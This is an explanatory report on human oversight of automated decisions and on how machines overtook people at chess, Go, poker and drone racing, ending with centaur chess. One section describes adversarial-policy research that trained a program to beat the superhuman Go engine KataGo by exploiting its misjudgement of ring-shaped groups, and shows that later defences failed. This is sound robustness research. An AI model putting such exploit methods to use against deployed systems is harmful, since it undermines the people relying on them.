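# Human and machine decision-making in chess, surgery and military command: where machines win and what human oversight adds

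## What it means for a machine to win, and what a human check is for

Human oversight of a machine decision means that a person watches an automated system and can step in when it goes wrong. The person might override, suspend or disregard the system's output, which are the options listed in the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Hospitals, armies, courts and welfare offices all use some version of this. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require a person somewhere in an algorithmic decision.

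Machines now often make better decisions than people. They have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that statistical models typically match or beat human experts when researchers compare their predictions. This puts the human supervisor in an awkward position, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 in a passage quoted in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this task impossible. Whether it is depends on what the machine does better and what the person is there to do.

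### The decision loop

A machine-assisted decision follows the same steps whether it concerns a chess move, an incision or an air strike. The machine takes in information and produces a recommendation, or proposed decision. A person may review the recommendation and may override it, replacing it with another decision. A person or device then acts, and people may or may not be able to observe the outcome.

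In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Their list stops at the action, but the outcome matters a great deal when judging whether a human reviewer helps. A chess game produces a result within hours. A surgeon learns how one patient fared, perhaps months later, and never learns how the same patient would have fared under a different plan. An officer who approves a strike may never find out who was in the building. Overrides also remove evidence, because if a doctor blocks a prescription, nobody finds out whether the drug would have done harm.

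The review step varies most between settings, and the simplest way to classify it is by what happens if the person does nothing.

When a person decides with machine advice, nothing happens until the person acts. Decision-support systems work this way, ranking options or proposing actions but leaving the formal decision to a person. When the machine decides and a person can veto, the decision goes ahead if the person does nothing. Many missile defences can work this way. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2016 count of more than thirty states with air, rocket and missile defences that can run autonomously under human supervision. When the machine decides and people audit afterwards, the decision has already taken effect by the time anyone reviews it.

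Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call required approval a gate and a veto a switch. They point out that a widely used scale of automation places the two only one level apart, as if the difference were small. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. On their account, a mandatory sign-off is still a gate even when it has become routine, and a later audit can correct only future decisions. The length of the delay does not matter in itself. A clerk who reviews each day's decisions in the evening, before the office releases them, can still stop any of them.

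One machine can fall under several arrangements at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

A machine can also move from one oversight arrangement to another over time. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which software prescribes acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' weekly, after they have gone out. From then on a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month. Utah had already used similar stages in a pilot of software from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department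 of Commerce's letter about that pilot, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), states that each stage opens only after the software has proved safe in the one before. Both pilots go straight from required approval to audit, with no stage in which a prescription waits a few hours in case a physician objects.

### Four ways to win

People say "the machine is better" to mean any of four things: it beats the best person head to head, it is right more often on average, it reaches the same quality faster, or its mistakes do less damage than a person's.

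Chess suits the head-to-head sense, because two players face each other under one set of rules and somebody keeps score. The usual yardstick is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the expected score of player A is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where the expected score means the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, the figure in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess. Now let A be the weaker player by 800 points. The exponent is 800/400 = 2, ten squared is 100, and E = 1/101, or about 1%. In 101 games the weaker player should collect a single point, from one win or two draws, and lose all the others.

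The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing, and ratings from separate pools of players cannot be compared directly. This complicated early comparisons of people and machines. *Giraffe* (2015), a thesis on a chess program that learned by reinforcement, put the best engines above 3200 and the world champion Magnus Carlsen at 2853, but warned that people and computers had played too few officially rated games to link the two scales accurately. Taken at face value, a gap of 347 points gives Carlsen an expected score of about 12%. If the link were off by 200 points, his expected score could be 4% or 30%.

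An Elo gap reflects the results of whole games, so it doesn't show what share of individual moves the weaker player gets right. That share may be high, since one bad move can be enough to lose. A player with almost no chance against an engine might therefore still, in principle, notice something the engine missed.

Outside games, a machine can easily win in some of the four senses but not others. Suppose 1,000 photographs of skin lesions include 50 cancers. A machine misses 12 of the cancers and raises 28 false alarms, for 40 errors. A typical dermatologist misses 4 and raises 56 false alarms, for 60 errors. The best dermatologist in the country makes 30 errors. The machine finishes in a minute, compared with two days for the doctors.

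The machine is right 96% of the time and the typical dermatologist 94%, but the machine loses to the best dermatologist. It also misses three times as many cancers as the typical dermatologist, which most people would consider a worse way to fail. Whether it is faster at equal quality depends on whether quality means the number of errors or the harm they do. Crootof and colleagues note more generally that false alarms and misses often differ in seriousness, and that reducing one usually increases the other.

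### Prediction and valuation

In the invented case, the machine misses eight more cancers than the dermatologist but raises 28 fewer false alarms. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than three and a half times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the dermatologist. No one can learn from a photograph how much worse a missed cancer is. That judgement is a matter of valuation, which means deciding which outcome is wanted, rather than prediction, which means estimating what is the case or what will happen.

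Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, draw the same distinction in economic terms. They treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction and reserve the word "judgment" for the process of determining payoffs. In a biopsy decision, the machine supplies p, the probability that a lesion is cancer, and people judge w, how many times worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. A doctor who wants to minimise expected harm should order the biopsy when p × w is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is greater than 1/(1 + w). That threshold is just under 5% if w is 20 and about 22% if w is 3.5. Two clinics using these values would therefore make different decisions about a patient with a 10% probability of cancer, even if both trusted the same machine's predictions.

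In practice, people make many of the value judgments before a model is used on a patient. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes how they choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training, and may add a threshold rule that turns a probability into a treatment decision. Doctors can set their own threshold if the model gives them only a probability, but a recommendation to operate already depends on a threshold that someone chose.

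A reviewer can therefore disagree with a recommendation by doubting the probability or by rejecting the threshold. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judges, allows for this in its framework by assuming that judges may weigh considerations besides anyone's prediction. Scoring judges purely on predictive accuracy counts some decisions based on those considerations as mistakes.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that better prediction makes human valuation more important, at least in war. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, and armies may have neither. Economic theory offers more qualified support. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment complement each other as long as judgment is not too difficult, and that in complex environments much depends on whether better prediction makes it possible to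 automate the decision altogether. Valuation also doesn't have to happen case by case. Baum and Laux describe a form of oversight in which people set limits and authorisations before the system runs. The need for human values is therefore a good reason for people to set the threshold for a biopsy, but a weaker reason to have someone approve each one.

### Reasons for a human check

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human in the loop to play, and complain that lawmakers seldom specify which one they mean. Arguments about oversight rely mostly on four reasons.

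- **Catching errors.** Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began seizing wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of its accusations wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the whole drop need not be the reviewers' doing, and 44% is a dismal figure for a checked process. A reviewer need not be better than the machine overall to be useful here, provided the mistakes the reviewer catches outweigh the good recommendations the reviewer spoils.

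- **Supplying missing information.** A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available. The physician may know that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one. *Man and machine* points to the cost of this wider view: a judge in the courtroom sees things the machine does not, and is also open to noise such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a statistical test for the useful part. Among cases that look the same in the machine's data, do the human's predictions still track the outcomes? If so, the person may know something extra, though not necessarily enough to beat the machine.

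- **Setting values.** Besides choosing thresholds, people may refuse to act on a prediction that is statistically accurate but reflects a bias society rejects.

- **Bearing responsibility.** Someone should answer for the result. Crootof and colleagues think this fair when the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the person is what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", there to soak up blame for a system that others designed and bought.

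Some of the remaining roles have little to do with accuracy. A person can give reasons to those affected, show respect for their dignity, or slow a process that runs dangerously fast. A lawmaker might accept somewhat worse decisions in exchange for these benefits. That choice is defensible, but whoever makes it should not also present the reviewer as a safety measure.

A reviewer who is supposed to catch errors can fail by becoming a rubber stamp, whose approval no longer depends on whether the recommendation is right. A high approval rate does not prove that this has happened, because even an excellent reviewer will approve nearly everything if the machine is right 99 times in 100. A reviewer who rejects one file in twenty at random looks active but contributes nothing. A reviewer is a rubber stamp if their catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations they override) equals their false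 override rate (the share of right ones they override).

Agreement rates do not provide that comparison. In another Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A physician who approved everything unread would produce the same figures as a careful one working with excellent software. The EDPS checklist suggests a more informative measure, in which organisations regularly inject anomalies and record how accurately reviewers respond.

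Even an attentive reviewer may not produce complementarity, where human and machine together do better than either alone. A doctor who improves with machine advice but still does worse than the machine alone does not meet this standard. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that on average the combinations did not meet it. The experiments came from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they involved much weaker machines than today's. According to MIT Sloan, where the three researchers work, the combinations did best in creative work and in tasks where the human alone outperformed the AI.

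## How machines overtook the best players, from chess to Go and poker

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon produced an early chess program, and Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. It took thirty-nine years. Machines later overtook the best players in other games, in some cases much faster.

| Year | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Checkers | Chinook took the world title after the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness |
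| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| 1997 | Othello | Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| 2017 | Two-player no-limit poker | Libratus beat four top professionals |
| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league |
| 2022 | Drone racing | Swift won races against champion pilots on an indoor track |
| 2025 | Drone racing, onboard sensors only | MonoRace won a knockout tournament against human champions |

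The early games on this list suit computers well because the rules never change, everyone agrees who has won, and a program can play out a possible future with very little computation. Few decisions in a hospital or an army have even one of these advantages.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

A classical chess program searches a tree of possible moves and replies to a set depth. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. This is called minimax, because one side picks the highest score available and the other the lowest.

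Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has two replies to each. The scores are in pawns, from White's side.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +9 | −2 |
| C | +2 | +3 | +2 |

Move B can lead to the best position in the table, but only if Black blunders. White should play C, which guarantees at least +2.

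Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer while examining fewer positions. Once the program has worked out that A is worth +1 and that Black's first reply to B gives −2, it can drop B without examining the second reply, because Black already has an answer that makes B worse than A. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead (four by each side) means scoring about 2.3 trillion positions. Alpha-beta pruning cuts that to about 3 million if the program examines the best moves first.

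The scores come from an evaluation function, which in this generation of programs was a formula people wrote by hand. It adds up features of the position, each multiplied by a weight. A queen might count for nine points and a rook for five, with a bonus for a well-sheltered king and a penalty for weak pawns. The program's strength depends on this formula and the depth of its search, and a deep search can make up for a crude formula.

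IBM's Deep Blue was fast enough to search deeply. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put its speed at 200 million positions a second, compared with two for Kasparov. At Deep Blue's speed, searching the full tree to a depth of eight half-moves would take over three hours, while searching the ideally pruned tree would take less than a fiftieth of a second.

Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996, though it won one of the games. It won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, but six games are far too few to establish even that. Kasparov accused IBM of cheating and, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, stood by the charge for nearly 20 years. The match showed that a machine could beat the champion, but did not establish that machines were now better.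 Three matches in 2002 and 2003 between top players and programs on ordinary computers ended in draws. People stopped holding major matches of this kind only after such a program beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006.

### AlphaGo and learning from self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, and capture groups of stones by filling the last empty point next to them. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, but the harder problem is judging who is ahead. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea, whereas a group of Go stones may be worth a great deal or nothing depending on whether it survives, which may not become clear for a hundred moves.

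The best Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a position's value by playing many quick games from it to the end. The method became popular around 2006, and programs using it had reached strong amateur level by the time AlphaGo appeared. Silver, Huang and colleagues added two neural networks to the search in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016).

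AlphaGo's policy network takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. Google DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted an expert's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favor moves that led to wins. The copy beat the original, which had only learned to imitate people, in more than 80% of games.

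The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. Training it on complete human games worked badly. Consecutive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games. The team instead trained it on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game.

AlphaGo combined the two in a search. At each step down the tree it followed the move with the highest value of

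Q + u, where u is proportional to P/(1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the lines already tried through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with P = 0.40 that the search has tried seven times gets a bonus proportional to 0.05, while an untried move with P = 0.10 gets twice as much. The search therefore starts with plausible moves, returns to those that turn out well and occasionally tries unlikely ones. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout, updated Q and N along the line, and began again. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

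The policy network trained to imitate human players worked better inside this search than the stronger network trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo's network put the chance of a human playing its 37th move in the second game against Lee at 1 in 10,000. A later version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017.

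The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned by playing itself. A single network, which starts with random weights, proposes moves and estimates the winner. The program chooses its moves with a tree search, guided by the network, that picks better moves than the network would alone. The team then trains the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner of each game, which makes the search stronger in the next round of games.

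AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but lost to it, which suggests that imitating experts had been limiting how well the machine played.

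AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. In 2020 Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, added a neural network of its own and regained first place.

Progress from amateur to champion strength became much faster. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) dates the first commercial chess computers, which played at expert level, to 1977, twenty years before Deep Blue's win. Go programs took about ten years to reach champion strength after the first successes of Monte Carlo tree search, and AlphaGo Zero took days, starting from random play.

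The gap between machines and the best humans is now so wide that it is hard to measure. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* states that no human has exceeded 3,900. Taken literally, that difference means the best human would score about one point in 1,600 games. The earlier warning about separate pools of players applies, since a rating that high can come only from games between machines. The AlphaGo Zero figure is also from 2017. The 347-point gap in chess is from 2015, before AlphaZero and Stockfish's neural network, so today's chess gap is probably wider.

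Speed of calculation still matters. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and search added more than 2,100 points.

### Why poker needed another method

Chess and Go players see the whole position, so in principle each position has one correct value. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent thinks it means, and therefore on how the player bets when holding other cards.

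In a simplified poker hand, the pot holds 2 chips. Anna has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and can bet 2 chips. Ben sees the bet but not her cards, and must call or fold. Anna always bets the unbeatable hand. If she never bluffs with the worthless one, Ben folds whenever she bets, and she wins the pot half the time, for an average of 1 chip. If she always bluffs, Ben calls every time. She then wins 4 chips half the time and loses 2 the other half, which again averages 1. If she bluffs with half her worthless hands, she averages 1.5 chips whatever Ben does.

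Her best plan is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. She then has to choose at random, since Ben could exploit any pattern he noticed.

Real poker has far too many situations to solve this way by hand, so programs learn the probabilities by regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and calculates how many more chips each action it could have taken would have won. It keeps a running total of these differences, called regrets, and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. If the totals are +6 for calling, +2 for raising and −3 for folding, it next calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps separate totals for every decision point and weights the regrets by how likely chance and the opponent's actions are to lead there. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over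 many rounds approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy.

Libratus used this family of methods to beat professionals. An equilibrium strategy may win less from a weak player than one designed to exploit that player's mistakes, but if the players alternate seats, no opponent can beat it on average, even one who knows the strategy. Self-play in Go had no such guarantee in practice.

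### Real-time games and drones

StarCraft II, a war game, combines hidden information with continuous play. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank in 2019, which put it among the best players but did not make it champion. In drone racing, the machine must also control a physical aircraft. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that flew with one camera and a motion sensor and won a knockout tournament against three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, while the fastest human time in the published bracket was 19.14. None of its three opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and MonoRace did not record one in the final either. In January 2026 the human champion MinChan Kim beat a different team's drone 5–4 after it hit a gate in the deciding race, according to the organisers' press release, *A2RL Drone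 Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (ITWeb, 2026). These drones are faster than the best pilots, but it is much less clear whether they are more reliable.

Simulation explains part of this. MonoRace's control network learned to fly in millions of simulated attempts, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it did not accurately model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. Go programs cannot have this problem, because their simulator is the game itself, but they turned out to have a different one.

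### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary, which exploited a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

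This second attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. When the original program examined 4,096 positions a move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans, the attack won 97.3% of games. At ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

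The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the same strategy himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

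KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it then won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly by training new adversaries against each. At 65,536 positions a move, a new adversary won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that had practised on many more ring positions. A version that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence lost 42% of its games. The third defence used a different type of neural network, in case the original type was causing the weakness, and the new program lost 78%.

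Protecting a program against one known attack took few resources, and the defences made new attacks harder to find. One adversary that beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 positions a move won only 4% at 4,096. But none of the three defences withstood new attacks, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, which people can learn to handle quickly.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never see the strange positions in which its judgement fails. AlphaGo Zero's training was odd in a similar way. It learned to read "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, much later than many subtler ideas.

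An Elo rating averages over the opponents a player has faced, so it is a poor guide to how the player would do against the worst possible opponent. This matters more when someone might look for weaknesses in the software, as a fraudster or an enemy army might, than when software reads scans for tumours and has no opponent. Even without an opponent, an unusual case could expose a similar fault by accident, though the Go experiments don't show how often that would happen.

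These results are also mixed evidence for human oversight. An ordinary player could have spotted KataGo's mistake and overridden it, despite having no chance of beating the program in a normal game. But that player would have had to trust their own reading of the board over the program's 99% confidence. People had used KataGo for years as a training partner and analyst, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before another machine found it.

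### What players learned from the machines

After losing to AlphaGo, Ke Jie said that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go. Professionals began correcting their play. A study by Choi and others, summarised by Bilalić and colleagues, found that the quality of players' moves had been roughly flat until a strong free program appeared in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and by two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

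A natural experiment in South Korea makes the software a likely cause of the players' improvement. Go players serving in the army had no access to it and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

The style of play changed too, though not entirely because of AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the fate of each group of stones depended on the rest of the board in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence began to increase after 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Players now seem willing to leave more fights unresolved. They also make more errors as those fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates stay low.

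Chess players made no comparable jump. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect from neural engines among the best. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when strong software and the internet reached their homes. One plausible explanation is that chess players had already trained with superhuman engines for years when AlphaZero arrived, while Go players went from amateur-level to superhuman software almost at once.

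In most of this work, players had to infer why the machine's moves were good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to make the lesson explicit in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to go beyond existing human knowledge, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied the positions, and all got better at solving them. Four players are too few to estimate reliably how much a typical grandmaster would gain, or whether the gain would carry over into tournament play.

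## What a human added to a chess engine, and when that stopped

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player had a PC running the chess software of his choice. He called this format Advanced Chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled hoping that pairing a player with a computer would produce the best chess anyone had ever played.

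The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, and he concluded that the PCs had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. The match could not show whether a human with a computer was any better than the computer alone.

### The 2005 freestyle tournament

In 2005 the website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament open to people, programs and any mixture of the two. Mixed teams became known as centaurs. About fifty teams played in the qualifier, and stronger entrants joined for the main event, where each side had an hour per game plus 15 seconds a move.

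Many people expected Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, to reach the PAL-CSS Freestyle final, but both of its entries were eliminated in the main event. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Only one was a machine playing alone, and it lost to a grandmaster using weaker hardware.

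The eighth team, ZackS, turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton (US rating 1685) and Zackary Stephen (just under 1400), using three ordinary computers. They won the final 2½–1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Four games are a small sample, but the pair had also scored 12½ out of 15 in the two opening stages.

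Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone", and also to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. This is now called Kasparov's law.

### What the human partner did

Cramton and Stephen described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They chose openings they knew well. During a game they shortlisted moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience or on which moves the engines agreed on. Each then investigated different lines. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of different engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

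They considered their knowledge of each engine's habits one of their main strengths. Engines of that period could badly misjudge a position if something decisive happened just beyond the depth of their search, a fault called the horizon effect. A person who knew which positions an engine tended to misjudge could make it search further along a particular line.

The third game of the final shows most of this. Dobrov had found a good answer to their usual opening, so they switched to another, which Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the server. On move 16 they played an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game. By then they had more time on the clock than when they started, while Dobrov had used about six minutes. On move 23 almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but they played a queen move instead, to push Dobrov's queen onto a worse square. They won, but that doesn't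 prove the queen move was better, and they played the pawn move a turn later.

Such overrides were rare among good teams. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* says the best freestyle players overrode the machine only a handful of times per game, while grandmasters were too confident to leave it alone. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that the human usually contributed little chess judgment and mainly decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed.

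### Testing the claim

Playchess hosted eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and a human-machine team consistently took first place (Shoresh and Loewenstein, *Modeling the Centaur*, 2024). The later events make the amateurs' win look less typical. The second winner ran on Hydra's hardware (ChessBase, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In the sixth event, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first of 112 entrants in the qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007) but only sixth in the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). The winning team included Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the leading engine Rybka, so the team's success may have owed as much to knowledge of the software as to chess judgment.

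Tournament results combine the effects of the people, the hardware and luck, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to measure the quality of the moves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He had done this in 2010 using Rybka 3, but many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which could have biased the results in those teams' favour. He therefore repeated the study with Stockfish 4, released in 2013.

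Regan had Stockfish analyse 4,374 performances, each covering at least 100 moves, from freestyle events, engine tournaments and correspondence championships. He used three measures:

- **Move matching** is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice.
- **Raw error** is the average value lost per move. If the best move is worth +0.60 pawns and the player chooses one worth +0.45, the error is 0.15.
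- **Scaled error** adjusts this for how far ahead one side is, because players give away more in lopsided positions.

He left out positions where either side was more than three pawns ahead.

The main comparison was between 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone from the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each should have taken about half of the top places. On move matching, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both error measures, they took slightly fewer than half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the teams because the engines' best results came from matches with longer thinking times than the teams had.

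These results favour the centaurs, but less clearly than Kasparov's law suggests. Agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure of quality, since a human idea that Stockfish misses counts as a mistake. Counts of top places don't show how the average team performed. Correspondence players have almost unlimited time, so their games don't isolate the human's contribution. Overall, the results suggest that the best human-engine teams of 2005–2008 played about as well as the best engines, and perhaps better.

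### When a program chooses the engine

If the human's main job was choosing between engines, a program might learn to do it. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested this with two programs of similar strength: Maia, which had learned to imitate human players rated around 1900, and a version of Leela that had learned only from playing itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" picked between their choices. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish.

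| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A trained manager | 0.54 |
| A manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing by itself at its deepest setting, but it was only a moderately good manager. The engine evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela would. The trained manager started with no chess knowledge and was not given the two proposed moves. It used the position to predict which partner would do better. This supports Kasparov's view that knowing your partners can matter more than chess skill, but it also means a program can do the human's job.

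Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela. Both kinds of manager still improved on Leela alone when the gap in strength was modest, but neither did when it was larger. The simulating manager, which had access to the opponent's program as no real player does, continued to find large gains. Maia could therefore still help, but only in a small number of important positions that the other managers could not identify.

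Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) found in *Diversifying AI* that variety still helped at a superhuman level, without a human or human-like partner. They trained a group of AlphaZero players within one network and rewarded them for reaching different kinds of position. The players came to specialise in different openings. The best of them was 30 Elo points stronger than the ordinary AlphaZero, and a program that chose among them raised the lead to 50.

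### Correspondence chess today

People still play alongside engines in correspondence chess, where they have days or weeks for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) generally lets them use whatever software they like. If a human can still add something to an engine, it should show in the results of these games.

Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between top-rated ICCF players now end in draws, and gives the strength of the engines as a primary cause. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) gives the same figure for top engines, compared with 65–75% for elite human play.

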